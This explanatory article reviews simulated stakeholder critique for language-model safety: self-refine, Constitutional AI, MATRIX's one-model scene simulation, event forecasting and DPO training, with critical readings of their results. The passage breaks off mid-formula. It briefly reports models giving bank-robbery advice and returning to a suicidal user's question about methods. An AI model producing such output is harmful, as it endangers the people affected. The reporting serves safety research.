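# Simulated stakeholder critique: having a language model object on behalf of the people its answers affect

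## What simulated stakeholder critique is and how it differs from other self-criticism

Simulated stakeholder critique is a technique for improving a language model's answers. The model drafts an answer, writes objections to it in the voices of simulated stakeholders, and then revises the draft in light of those objections. A stakeholder is any person or group the answer could affect if someone acted on it, whether or not they take part in the conversation. For example, a tenant has a stake in the advice a chatbot gives to a landlord.

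The technique is a safety measure against advice that suits the person asking but can hurt people outside the conversation. A filter for offensive or illegal content often misses such advice. The simulated objections give developers a safety signal, meaning information about possible harm that they can use to change an answer or train a model. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version called MATRIX, in which one model plays everyone in a scene around the request. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces another version, which forecasts events and describes how they would affect different population groups.

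### The steps

The model first writes an ordinary draft. The model or the developer then lists groups that the draft could affect. For each group, the model receives a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person or group member, and writes that person's likely objections to the draft. The next step combines the objections into a critique, a text that states what is wrong with the draft. This can be as simple as pasting the objections one after another, or it can involve ranking or summarizing them. The model then rewrites the draft with the critique in view.

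As an optional last step, developers can run the simulation in advance on thousands of requests and use the revised answers for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on selected examples. If the training works, the model gives the revised kind of answer straight away, so users don't have to wait for a slow simulation. Both of the systems above include this step.

Every step involves choices. The choice of which groups to list probably matters most, because the model won't object on behalf of a group that isn't listed, however badly the answer would treat its members.

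### Self-critique and written principles

Most of this method comes from earlier work on self-critique, in which a model criticises its own drafts in its own voice. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) prompted a single model first for a draft, then for feedback on the draft, and then for a new version. The third prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback so that the model does not repeat old mistakes. The loop runs until the feedback contains a stopping signal or, in their experiments, until four rounds have passed. The task prompt sets the standard, such as faster code or a more engaging reply, and the feedback lists where the draft falls short of it.

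How much this helps depends on the task. GPT-4's preference score on dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its score on mathematics problems barely moved, from 92.9% to 93.1%. In mathematics, the models had trouble detecting errors. ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the gains grew to more than 5% when an outside source could flag wrong answers. A second look therefore does little unless the model can recognise a fault once a prompt directs it there. Madaan and colleagues also compared specific feedback with generic feedback such as "improve this". On a task of reversing the sentiment of a text, specific feedback scored 43.2, generic feedback 31.2 and no feedback 0. On code optimisation the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively. This gives some reason to expect that a concrete objection from a particular group will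 improve a model's revision more than a general request to be fair, though perhaps not by much.

Constitutional revision is critique and revision guided by written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic moved the standard for critique from the task prompt to a list of 16 principles, which they chose in what they call a fairly ad hoc manner. Each principle pairs a request for criticism with a request for revision. One, for example, tells the model to identify ways in which its last response is harmful, unethical or socially biased, and then to rewrite it. The same model writes the draft, the critique and the revision. The team ran four rounds of this on each of 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then fine-tuned a model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

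The principle for each round is chosen at random, so it can fit the case poorly. In the paper's worked example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. By the fourth round, the model has already told the user not to steal, and its critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. The team found that adding principles to the list made the revisions more varied but did not raise the harmlessness scores.

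Some of the 32 principles in Anthropic's constitution refer to imagined people, but none has the model write as someone the answer would affect. One has the model consider whether its response is something a sensitive friend or therapist might say. Among the 16 that the team used for a later training stage, one mentions Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi, and another refers to the reactions of a "socially-aware audience". General principles can still lead the model to consider absent people. One mentions harm to "the human or others", and in the grocery example the first critique includes the point that petty theft can hurt store employees and lower-income communities. But this happens by chance, whereas stakeholder critique makes it a fixed step, with groups chosen for the request. Pang and colleagues argue for their own system on similar grounds, saying that models have difficulty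 applying abstract rules in context.

Bai and colleagues write that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop the principles, by which they mean real people helping to write the rules rather than a model imitating them. Their experiments used research models from 2022 and don't show whether any laboratory now trains its products on objections that a model imagines affected people would make.

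### One request, three critiques

The following is an invented illustration. It is not output from any of these systems, and the objections are not testimony from real people.

A landlord asks a chatbot to write a screening rule that requires three years of local rental history. The draft reads: "Applicants must show three consecutive years of renting in this city, with a reference from each landlord."

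A plain self-critique might point out that the rule does not define the city's boundary or specify which documents count as proof, and suggest naming the boundary and asking for signed leases. The revised rule is clearer and a little stricter. It is better by the landlord's standard, but it still excludes the same people as before, and perhaps a few more.

A critique based on a principle against social bias might read: "Requiring local history could disadvantage newcomers and minority groups, and may be unlawful in some places." The revision keeps the three-year requirement and adds advice to treat all applicants alike and to check the law. The critique identifies the right kind of problem, but not which newcomers lack the history or what they could show instead.

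In simulated stakeholder critique, the model speaks as the people its answer affects. A recent refugee says, "I have been here for eight months. The building I used to rent in is gone and so are my papers. I have a job and can show you payslips." A person leaving an abusive home says, "The lease was in my partner's name, so I have no record of renting. If you ring our old landlord for a reference, my partner may find out where I am moving." A small landlord says, "I own two flats, and if one tenant stops paying I miss the mortgage. If I can't ask for rental history, what can I check?" A revision that addresses all three objections would accept rental history from anywhere, payslips, or a guarantor, and would have the landlord ask an applicant before contacting anyone from a previous address.

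The objection about the phone call is the most useful one. The danger comes from how the landlord checks the history, so it would remain even if the rule asked for one year instead of three, defined its terms more clearly, or treated everyone equally. The small landlord's objection matters too, because without it the easiest revision is to drop screening altogether, which the person asking would probably ignore. But the illustration also shows how much the result depends on which stakeholders are chosen. Someone who listed only the two tenants, or only the landlord, would have ended up with a different rule. Taking on these voices changes where the model looks for problems, but an ordinary self-critique could in principle have raised the phone call too, since everything in the three objections was already available to the model.

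### Debate and AI preference feedback

Multi-agent debate superficially resembles simulated stakeholder critique because it also involves several voices. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave one question to several copies of a model, showed each copy the others' answers, and asked it to update its own. With three copies and two rounds, debate reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 67.0% for a single copy, 72.1% for a copy that reflected on its own answer, and 69.0% for a majority vote. On MMLU, a test of exam questions, debate raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.1%, while reflection alone lowered it to 57.7%.

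All the speakers in such a debate have the same task and are judged on correctness. Each copy contributes another line of reasoning, and the process succeeds when the copies settle on one answer, as Du and colleagues found they almost always did. That suits arithmetic, but the refugee and the small landlord have no single correct answer to settle on, and their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn. Du and colleagues also noticed that their copies were rather agreeable, perhaps because of how developers had trained them. If simulated stakeholders are too, their objections would probably be milder than those of real people.

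AI preference feedback ranks answers rather than objecting to them. In the version that Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a model receives two finished answers with instructions for rating them and outputs a pair of probabilities, such as 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. These labels then train a reward model, which scores answers while another model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. The judging model may write out its reasons before choosing, which improved its agreement with human raters, but the training uses only the label. The label shows a developer which answer the model ranks higher, but not how to repair either one.

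The team estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from a baseline without this training 71% of the time. The figure for a model trained on human labels was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the harmless dialogue task, people rated 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the one trained on human labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts how AI feedback has since spread beyond preference labels to evaluation and to scoring against written rubrics.

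A statistical treatment with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), expresses the substitution in notation. Training on human feedback relies on P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ given the request x. AI feedback replaces this with P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), which raises the questions of how closely the AI matches human judgement and how its bias affects the model that learns from it. Both questions are harder for stakeholder critique, because the AI has to match the judgement of a specific group, such as recent refugees or people who have left abusive partners, rather than that of people in general.

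### What a persona prompt does

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains persona prompts by the fact that a language model computes a likely continuation of a text, given the vast body of human writing it was trained on. If the text so far describes a character, the likely continuation is something that such a character might say. The characters come from novels, screenplays, biographies, interview transcripts and newspaper articles. A prompt for "a recent refugee" therefore draws on both what refugees have written and what everyone else has written about them, with no guarantee about the proportions. As a result, a persona can be closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to its members' own words (misportrayal), or show less variety than the group contains (flattening).

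On the same account, the model does not settle on one character. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a game of twenty questions in which the model has not picked an object in advance. Regenerating the final answer may produce a different object that is equally consistent with all the earlier replies. A simulated refugee is likewise one draw from many possible characters. A second run may produce one with different worries, so a system that asks each group only once takes a very small sample.

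Persona prompts reliably change what a model writes, but it is less clear whether they change its internal representations. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using historical figures such as Darwin. Given a detailed persona prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its identity in character every time. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and separate statements it represents as true from those it represents as false. The persona prompts changed these representations very little. Darwin's views on the ether are very different from a tenant's fear of a phone call, so the finding applies only loosely to simulated stakeholders, but it is consistent with the position of Pang and colleagues that role-play activates knowledge the model already has and creates none.

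A persona prompt also doesn't guarantee a stakeholder critique, since the persona may be an expert with nothing at stake. Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, had models draft an answer as a helpful assistant and then review it as an evaluator equipped with legal, ethical or psychological theory. In the landlord's case, an ethical evaluator would weigh duties and consequences on everyone's behalf, but neither role would speak as the person whose address might leak.

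### Model judges and win rates

Researchers usually test whether a method produces better answers by comparing its answers with another method's in pairs. A method's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer. Lee and colleagues had people rank answers without ties, so a win rate of 50% meant that two methods were equally good. When ties are allowed, a method that wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 40 and loses 20 has a win rate of only 40%, even though it won twice as often as it lost. Results should therefore list ties in a separate column, as those of Sun and colleagues do.

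In such comparisons, a language model often decides which of two answers is better. These model judges are fast, and their choices roughly match people's. Madaan and colleagues report correlations between GPT-4's choices and people's of 82%, 71% and 68% on three tasks. But the order of the two answers can sway a model judge, an effect called position bias. When labelling preferences, Lee and colleagues countered it by running every pair in both orders and averaging the results. Length can also distort the choices of both model and human judges. Both trained models in Lee and colleagues' study wrote longer answers than the baseline, so the team had to check that their advantage held after correcting for length. Length matters in stakeholder critique because a revision that responds to three objections will tend to be longer than the draft it replaces.

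For harmless dialogue, Lee and colleagues replaced win rates with human ratings of each answer as harmful or harmless, because many pairs of answers were equally safe and a forced ranking meant little.

### Two claims that can come apart

Supporters of simulated stakeholder critique may be claiming either that the objections improve answers or that the objections match what members of the affected group would say.

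A critique can improve an answer even if the critique is inaccurate. Bai and colleagues found that many of their largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but that the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. A simulated stakeholder's objection could work the same way. Suppose most refugees in the landlord's city have their papers but can't rent because the deposit is too large. The simulated refugee's complaint about lost documents would then misrepresent them, but a rule that accepts payslips would still let in some people whom the old rule excluded.

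Objections can also be accurate without improving the answer. All three objections in the example could be exactly what such people would say, and the revising model might still respond by refusing to write any screening rule and recommending a lawyer. The landlord would then go back to the original rule, and nobody would be better off. Li-Chen and colleagues found a similar overreaction. Their theory-guided evaluators improved performance on a test of truthfulness by 6.12% but worsened it on a test of bias detection by 6.10%, because the models dropped inferences that the context supported and gave neutral answers instead. Accurate objections may also be redundant. In the Constitutional AI experiments, large models did about as well when they revised their answers without writing a critique first, so a fair test of stakeholder critique has to include a model that is only told to rewrite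 its draft more safely.

The two claims need different evidence. Comparing answers written with and without the objections tests the first, and a model judge's win rate can contribute to that test as far as the judge is reliable. The win rate can't test the second, which requires asking members of the group and comparing what they say with the model's objections. A developer who only wants a less harmful screening rule may be able to tolerate a simulated refugee whose objections differ from those of real refugees. The difference becomes serious when someone presents the objections as refugees' own views or uses them as a reason not to ask refugees.

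## One model plays everyone in the scene: MATRIX

A monopolylogue is a stage show in which one performer plays all the characters. In MATRIX, which Pang and colleagues presented in 2024, a language model plays them all. The model drafts an answer, acts out what would happen if the user followed it, and revises the draft based on the outcome. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in these experiments, so the results mostly show what the method did for fairly weak models with little safety training.

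### From a draft to a scene

After drafting an answer, the model invents characters to fit the request and the draft. Pang and colleagues prompt it to create frontline workers, managers, staff of key government departments and ordinary civilians, each with a name, age, traits and status. They don't prompt it to identify who might suffer from the advice. For the landlord's screening rule, a refugee could appear only as an ordinary civilian, and nothing in the prompt makes that likely.

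One of the characters is a simulated user, who carries out the draft's advice one step at a time. The model also plays objects, such as a bank or a calculator. Each object is a short text describing its state, which the model updates when a character acts on it. The other characters respond to what they observe with actions, such as secretly setting off an alarm, and do not give opinions about the draft. The prompt for each of them contains an identity, a description of an incident and a question about how the character would react.

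The same model, given different prompts, also acts as a "social modulator". It rejects any action that isn't feasible, given common sense and the record of the scene so far. It also decides which other characters could know about an action and tells only them, so characters can keep secrets or deceive each other. After each feasible action, it writes a critique of the potential harm and adds it to the record. The scene ends when no character has anything left to do, or when the simulated user does something that makes no sense in the story. In the main experiments, scenes had at most four roles and 12 accepted actions.

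The modulator then summarises its record, and the model uses the summary to criticise and revise the draft. The revision prompt presents the consequences in the summary as what will happen if the user follows the draft, even though they come from a single run of an invented story.

Controlling who knows what could matter a great deal for the landlord's rule. Suppose the simulated landlord rings an applicant's old address for a reference, and the modulator passes news of the call to the applicant's former partner. The partner can then turn up at the new address, which exposes the danger even if no character thought to raise it as an objection. Exposing such dangers is probably the main thing that acting out a scene could add to a list of complaints, but it only works here if the former partner is one of the four characters.

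### The modulator writes the critiques

The modulator, a narrator with nothing at stake, criticises the draft on behalf of the affected characters, who never do so themselves. It is prompted to check whether an incident would harm "the agent", meaning the person who asked the question, or conflict with societal values, but not whether it would harm each of the other characters. Pang and colleagues describe every role as representing a stakeholder, which is true of what the characters do but not of how the draft is criticised.

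In one example from Pang and colleagues, a user asks how to steal money from a bank. The model's draft suggests robbery, card skimming and online fraud, and also mentions terrorist attacks. The scene has a robber, a bank employee and a policeman. The robber studies the bank's security, and the modulator comments that this may damage trust in the banking system. The employee tries to talk the robber out of it, and the modulator adds that customers and employees could suffer financial loss and distress. The robber escapes with the money, and the employee is "shocked and concerned". The critique of that reaction repeats the first one word for word, and the last critique warns of lost lives, although nobody in the scene has died.

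The combined critique includes danger to life, trauma and falling confidence in the police, which are plenty of reason to refuse the request. But it contains almost nothing that a bank employee would think of and an outsider wouldn't.

### Results when the model simulates before answering

The main experiments used Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, a family of open models without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, in sizes from 7 to 30 billion parameters. Pang and colleagues drew only 100 prompts from each of four datasets, so small differences in the results mean little. HH contains both helpful and harmful requests, while PKU-SafeRLHF, AdvBench and HarmfulQA focus on harmful ones. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, once in each order.

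The table gives MATRIX's win/tie/lose percentages for the 30-billion-parameter model. "Critique-revise" is the team's version of constitutional revision. RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) trains a model on pairs of answers, one written under a prompt that encourages harmless behaviour and the other under a prompt that encourages harmful behaviour.

| Comparison | HH | PKU-SafeRLHF | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
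|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation while answering, against the original model | 81/12/7 | 91/6/3 | 83/12/5 | 82/11/7 |
| Simulation while answering, against critique-revise | 94/5/1 | 89/6/5 | 80/8/12 | 81/12/7 |
| Simulation while answering, against debate | 77/11/12 | 88/7/5 | 71/10/19 | 77/14/9 |
| Simulation while answering, against OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo model | 57/10/33 | 71/8/21 | 91/3/6 | 54/6/40 |
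| Fine-tuned model, against critique-revise | 89/6/5 | 81/8/11 | 76/18/6 | 90/4/6 |
| Fine-tuned model, against RLCD | 66/13/21 | 62/20/18 | 44/15/41 | 50/17/33 |
| Fine-tuned model, against OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo model | 65/9/26 | 64/6/30 | 74/5/21 | 58/9/33 |

The lopsided 94/5/1 result against critique-revise is suspicious because MATRIX beat the original model's unrevised answers by only 81/12/7 on the same dataset. Critique-revise therefore seems to have done no better than no safety method, and perhaps worse, even though revision did help Bai and colleagues' models.

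Part of the explanation may be that the baseline is simpler than Constitutional AI. In their theory, Pang and colleagues replace the model's critique of each draft with one fixed critique written by people, and their illustration of the baseline shows only the instruction "Write a revision response that refrains from saying anything harmful." But the experiments ran four rounds of critique and revision, so the tested version may be closer to Constitutional AI than the illustrated one. Wizard-Vicuna may also be poor at criticising itself.

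If the baseline did work as illustrated, it is still a useful control, because it amounts to telling the model to rewrite its draft more safely. In the illustration, a user asks how to avoid leaving evidence at a crime. The model given only that instruction still recommends wearing gloves, while the model that simulates a witness tipping off the police declines and suggests talking to a professional. So describing specific consequences seems to help a weak model much more than a general request to be harmless. This fits with Madaan and colleagues' finding that specific feedback worked better than generic feedback on some tasks.

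But the comparison doesn't show that the improvement comes from the characters. None of the baselines has the model simply list a dozen things that might go wrong if someone followed the draft, though such a list would also be specific to the request.

Pang and colleagues varied the scene from one to seven agents and from one to 16 interactions, and the win rate against the original model rose with both. It was barely above 50% with a single interaction and passed 70% with more than four. They attribute the increase to the wider range of viewpoints. However, a bigger scene also produces more critiques and uses more computing, so a longer list of consequences might have had the same effect.

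One baseline, which partly controls for the amount of computation, generates 16 answers and uses a separately trained reward model to choose the best. MATRIX beat it by 78/8/14 on HH. However, an uncensored model may produce 16 harmful answers to a harmful request, and choosing among them then does little good.

The method also worked on other models, though the gains varied. On HH, MATRIX beat the unrevised answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 by 90/10/0. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, the results were 66/10/24 on HH and 52/18/30 on PKU-SafeRLHF. But MATRIX was very slow. In a timing test with the Mistral model, Pang and colleagues report that an ordinary answer took 3.46 seconds on average and one with simulation took 341.63 seconds, about a hundred times as long.

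### Training on the revised answers

Few people would wait almost six minutes for a chatbot to answer, so the team also used the simulations to produce data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The dataset that Pang and colleagues released for the 30-billion-parameter model has 18,000 examples: 6,000 on helpful questions, 6,000 on harmful questions and 6,000 from the simulations themselves.

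The model seems to have lost little general ability in training. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, stayed at 6.99, while a model trained only on critique-revise answers to harmful requests fell to 5.46. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved modestly on a test of social stereotypes, with accuracy rising from 0.34 to 0.48 on questions about age, from 0.44 to 0.50 on race and from 0.42 to 0.46 on gender. That test comes closest to measuring fairness towards people outside the conversation, and the trained model still got at least half of the questions wrong in each category.

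RLCD was the most competitive of the other training methods. The result on AdvBench was 44/15/41, close to a draw, even though RLCD doesn't simulate anybody. For openly harmful requests, then, simulating a scene may be an inefficient way to teach a model what it could learn from a pair of contrasting prompts.

On HH the tuned model beat RLCD by 66/13/21, but not all of that lead is about safety. GPT-4 was instructed to consider helpfulness and level of detail as well as harmlessness. When it judged harmlessness alone, the result was 46/38/16. The same change lowered the win rates against three other methods by 12 to 16 percentage points. The tuned model's answers are also longer than the original model's, which may have affected GPT-4's judgments.

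### The comparison with GPT-4

Pang and colleagues' boldest claim, that their tuned models surpass GPT-4 in alignment with human values, rests on ratings from 35 volunteers who compared answers to 100 harmful questions from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each volunteer judged 25 questions, giving 875 ratings for the 13-billion-parameter model, and the team collected another 875 for the 30-billion-parameter model. The volunteers read a scoring guide and OpenAI's usage policy, then chose between two anonymous answers or declared a tie. Overall, they preferred both tuned models to GPT-4.

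The sample answers make this less surprising. GPT-4's whole answer to a question about burning a car to destroy evidence is that it can't assist. The tuned model's answer also contains no instructions, but it has four paragraphs on criminal penalties, pollution, the danger to people nearby and the value of legal advice. A volunteer can reasonably prefer the longer refusal, since it might change someone's mind. But neither answer helps anyone burn the car, so the preference is weak evidence about which model is safer.

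Longer answers can also be riskier. One sample question comes from a user in a suicidal crisis. The tuned model offers more encouragement than GPT-4 and suggests a crisis line, but it returns to the user's question about methods, which GPT-4 does not address.

### Why training on harmless answers alone broke the simulation

Pang and colleagues also tested whether a tuned model could still benefit from running simulations, and found that the benefit depended heavily on the training data. The figures below are win rates against the original model on HH. They leave out ties, as shown by the fully tuned model's 93.3%, which comes from 84 wins and 6 losses.

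| Training data | Answering directly | Answering with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.0% |
| Harmless answers | 89.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmless and helpful answers | 85.2% | 63.3% |
| Harmless answers, helpful answers and simulations | 93.3% | 95.6% |

The 21.4% is a win rate, so simulation made the model's answers worse. The model had been beating the original in about nine out of ten decided comparisons, but it lost nearly four out of five when it ran a simulation first.

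Pang and colleagues say that including simulation data maintains the model's ability to simulate, but don't explain in detail what goes wrong without it. Probably a model trained only on cautious answers can no longer play a robber or give the modulator's short verdicts on what each character knows. It may refuse or give advice instead. The revision step would then rewrite a good draft to fit a useless story. The model's MT-Bench score also fell from 6.99 to 6.50, which suggests a broader loss of ability to follow instructions.

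This matters when a safety-trained chatbot simulates stakeholders, because some people in a realistic scene are unpleasant. A model that won't portray an abusive partner can't show what that partner would do with the victim's new address.

### The theorem

Pang and colleagues also give a proof that MATRIX is at least as likely as critique-revise to produce a harmless and helpful answer to any request. It holds if

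√ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^(−λ)).

The symbol ξ denotes the highest probability that a model will produce a harmless and helpful result when it revises a draft with the fixed critique in view.

Let P be the probability that an answer revised with all n critiques from the simulation is acceptable. Let Q be the probability that n separate answers, each revised with one of the critiques, are all acceptable. The proof assumes that the critiques satisfy (1/n) log(P/Q) ≤ λ for every n. Suppose, for example, that each critique used alone produces an acceptable answer with probability p, independently of the others. Then Q = pⁿ, and the assumption becomes (1/n) log P − log p ≤ λ. The first term shrinks towards zero as the simulation gets longer, which leaves p ≥ e^(−λ). So if λ is small, almost every critique would be enough by itself to produce an acceptable answer.

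With λ = 0.1, e^(−λ) is about 0.905. Subtracting this from 1 and taking the square root gives 0.308, so √ξ must be below 0.692 and ξ below about 0.48. With λ = 0.5, the same steps require ξ to be below about 0.14. So if a typical simulated critique works 90% of the time, MATRIX does at least as well as a fixed critique that never works more than 48% of the time. If the simulated critique works 61% of the time, the fixed one must never work more than 14% of the time. The proof also assumes that all the critiques together work at least as well as any one of them, and these two assumptions already contain most of what the theorem is supposed to show.

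A bigger problem is that ξ has to be a maximum over all possible instructions, because the proof in the appendix uses it as an upper limit on how well the fixed critique works for every request. One easy question is therefore enough to make the theorem inapplicable in practice. If someone asks for the capital of France, the draft is fine, and it will almost certainly still be fine after the model rewrites it to avoid harm. If the revision is acceptable 99% of the time, ξ is at least 0.99, and the condition then requires λ to be below about 0.000025.

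Pang and colleagues argue that the condition is easy to satisfy, because human-written rules are abstract and have to serve every kind of request. That is a good reason to expect a fixed critique to fail on difficult requests, but the maximum depends on the easiest request. Applying the condition to each request separately would probably repair the argument, since the proof considers one request at a time, but the argument would then cover only the requests on which the fixed critique does badly.

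The proof also lets the number of interactions grow without limit, but the longest simulations in the experiments had 16. The team did not estimate ξ or λ. The case for MATRIX therefore rests on the experiments.

### Shared blind spots

An obvious objection to MATRIX is that one model writes all the characters, so they all draw on the same knowledge. If the model doesn't associate reference calls with the danger of revealing someone's address, adding more characters won't bring it up, and the modulator won't detect the omission. The feasibility check could make this worse. It rejects events that conflict with the model's common sense, which may include some of what happens to refugees or to people leaving violent homes if the model was trained on little text about it.

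Pang and colleagues answer part of this by arguing that a model learns a great deal about social norms from its training text, but that this knowledge is fragmented and underused until role-play activates it. The results with Wizard-Vicuna fit this account. The model's training text presumably showed that robberies frighten bank staff, but the model still gave advice on robbing banks until it simulated the consequences.

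An experiment that used different models for the draft and the simulation supports both the objection and the reply. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the draft and the 30-billion-parameter model ran the simulation, the result against GPT-3.5-Turbo was 61/31/8. With the models swapped, it was 47/44/9. The simulating model's knowledge does seem to get into the answer, which fits the reply, and a less capable simulator contributes less, which fits the objection. The exact figures call for some caution, because the result with the larger model in both roles was 66/28/6, while the main experiment gives 57/10/33 for what appears to be the same comparison.

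The reply works well for bank robbery and for most of the test prompts, which likewise ask for help with something that almost any model can recognise as harmful once a prompt draws attention to it. These prompts don't test whether a simulation finds harms that only the affected people would know about. GPT-4's verdicts can't settle this, because if GPT-4 doesn't know about those harms either, it won't mark an answer down for ignoring them. So the objection still applies to cases like the landlord's, where the advice looks harmless and the danger depends on details of other people's lives.

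When one model writes every character, it can also make them too cooperative. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared conversations written entirely by one model, which had both characters' goals and secrets, with conversations between two separate agents that each had only their own. In a bargaining task, buyers and sellers reached a deal 94% of the time when one model wrote both, but only 30% of the time when they were separate agents. Separate agents that could see each other's goals and secrets still didn't match the single model's success at bargaining, so the shared information can't be the whole explanation. After the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the single-model conversations, separate agents using it reached a deal 93% of the time, probably because they had learned to be agreeable rather than to negotiate.

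Zhou and colleagues list MATRIX among the more omniscient simulations. This seems a little harsh, since MATRIX prompts each character separately and the modulator filters out what a character couldn't know. But the modulator has access to everything, and a third of the fine-tuning data comes from simulations, so unrealistic habits could pass to the tuned model in the same way. A simulated tenant who quickly accepts the landlord's terms would hide the conflict the developer needs to see.

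### After 2024

A follow-up paper, *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs* (October 2024), uses the simulator for something broader than safety. The simulated scenes supply realistic situations from which a model writes new training requests. Llama-3-8B-Base, an open model from Meta, was trained on 20,000 of the resulting examples and outperformed Meta's own instruction-trained version, which was trained on more than 10 million, on two tests of general helpfulness. This suggests that simulated scenes are a good source of varied training material, but the characters in them help to invent requests and don't need to object to an answer.

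The closest successor on the safety side is the 2025 event-forecasting system of Sun and colleagues. They also started from an uncensored Wizard-Vicuna model and had a GPT model judge 100 prompts per dataset. Their system's advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF shrank when they switched to GPT-4o-mini, a better-trained commercial model. They suggest that such a model may already know enough about consequences for the forecast to add less. MATRIX might lose some of its advantage in the same way. Sun and colleagues did not compare their system with MATRIX, so their results don't show which works better.

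## Forecasting events and asking the groups they affect

Some advice harms people slowly and far from the person who asked for it. Sun and colleagues at the University of Illinois give the example of Medicare Part D, an American programme from 2006 that aimed to make medicines affordable for older people but created barriers for those on low incomes. Whereas MATRIX acts out a single scene among a few characters, their system, released in June 2025, forecasts events in society at large. It then describes how the events would affect different population groups, and the model uses those descriptions to revise its advice.

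### From a draft to a graph of events

The search starts from the request and the draft answer. A forecasting model lists events that could follow if someone acted on the draft, then events that could follow from each of those, and so on. The model searches breadth-first, finishing each level of events before starting the next, so near-term consequences come before remote ones. An event can have several causes.

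The forecasting model gives each event a short description and tags for likelihood, severity and timing. Likelihood and severity can each be low, medium or high, and the timing tag places the event within days, months or years of the advice. The search stops at a fixed depth, or earlier if every event at some level has a low likelihood.

The likelihood tag gives the chance of an event assuming that the events leading up to it have happened, which makes events late in a chain look more likely than they are. If "high" meant 70%, a chain of three such events would occur only 34% of the time (0.7³), but the last event would still be tagged "high". Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't model the uncertainty in how events unfold.

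The paper counts it as an advantage that the forecasting model doesn't need to share human values, because it only predicts what happens next. This seems too generous, because rating severity is a value judgement, and a model that gives little weight to evictions could rate them as minor. The experiments don't test the claim either, because the forecaster was GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model with safety training.

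### From events to groups

The system ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps only the top few. For each one, a model names the groups that the event would significantly affect, for better or worse, such as small business owners or rural communities. The system then prompts the forecasting model to say how the event would probably affect each of the most important groups, what concerns the group's members might have and what specific experience they might bring.

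Sun and colleagues call this a critique prompt. Unlike the persona prompts in the landlord example, it has the model describe a group from the outside instead of speaking as one of its members, and it asks about a forecast event instead of the draft. The system combines the descriptions with a summary of the most critical events, and the original model uses them to rewrite its draft. The cycle can then repeat.

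The order of these steps matters because the system discards most events before it considers any groups. In an invented example, the forecaster might predict two harms from the landlord's screening rule. One is that the landlord will turn away newcomers with steady jobs, which is highly likely and moderately severe. The other is that a call to a previous address will tell an abusive ex-partner where an applicant is moving, which is unlikely but very severe. Suppose the ranking multiplies the likelihood and severity tags, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. Turning away newcomers then scores 6, the phone call scores 3, and any event with two medium tags scores 4. With enough medium events on the list, the phone call drops out, and the system never considers people who have left abusive homes. A stakeholder method should be good at finding harms that are rare across the population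 but grave for a small group, and this ranking can discard them.

### What a forecast costs

The number of events grows quickly with depth. Sun and colleagues estimate that the search requires computation on the order of b^d, where b is the number of events that follow from each event and d is the depth. They don't report the values they used, so the settings below are only illustrative.

If the model predicts three new events from each event, to a depth of three, the forecast contains 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 events. If the system keeps five of them and picks three groups for each, the model writes 15 critiques. Assuming one call per expansion, the forecast takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 calls. Naming the groups takes another five, the critiques take 15, and the draft, event summary and revision take three, for a total of 36 calls per question. A fourth level would bring the forecast to 120 events and 40 calls,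 but the number of critiques would stay at 15.

In these settings, 34 of the 39 events never reach the group stage. The team suggests cutting off unlikely branches early to save computation, but that would remove rare harms even sooner.

### Training on the revisions

As with MATRIX, developers can pay this cost in advance. Sun and colleagues used 12,000 prompts from the HH dataset to train a Wizard-Vicuna model on its own revised answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced this method as a simpler alternative to training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it. Each training example consists of a request x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Training lowers the loss

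L = −log σ( β [ log( P_θ(y_w | x) / P_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( P_θ(y_l | x) / P_ref(y_l | x) ) ] ).

P_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and P_ref is the probability that a fixed reference copy of the model assigns to it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The formula comes from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to maximise a reward r minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. The model that best meets this goal satisfies

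r(x, y) = β log( P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x),

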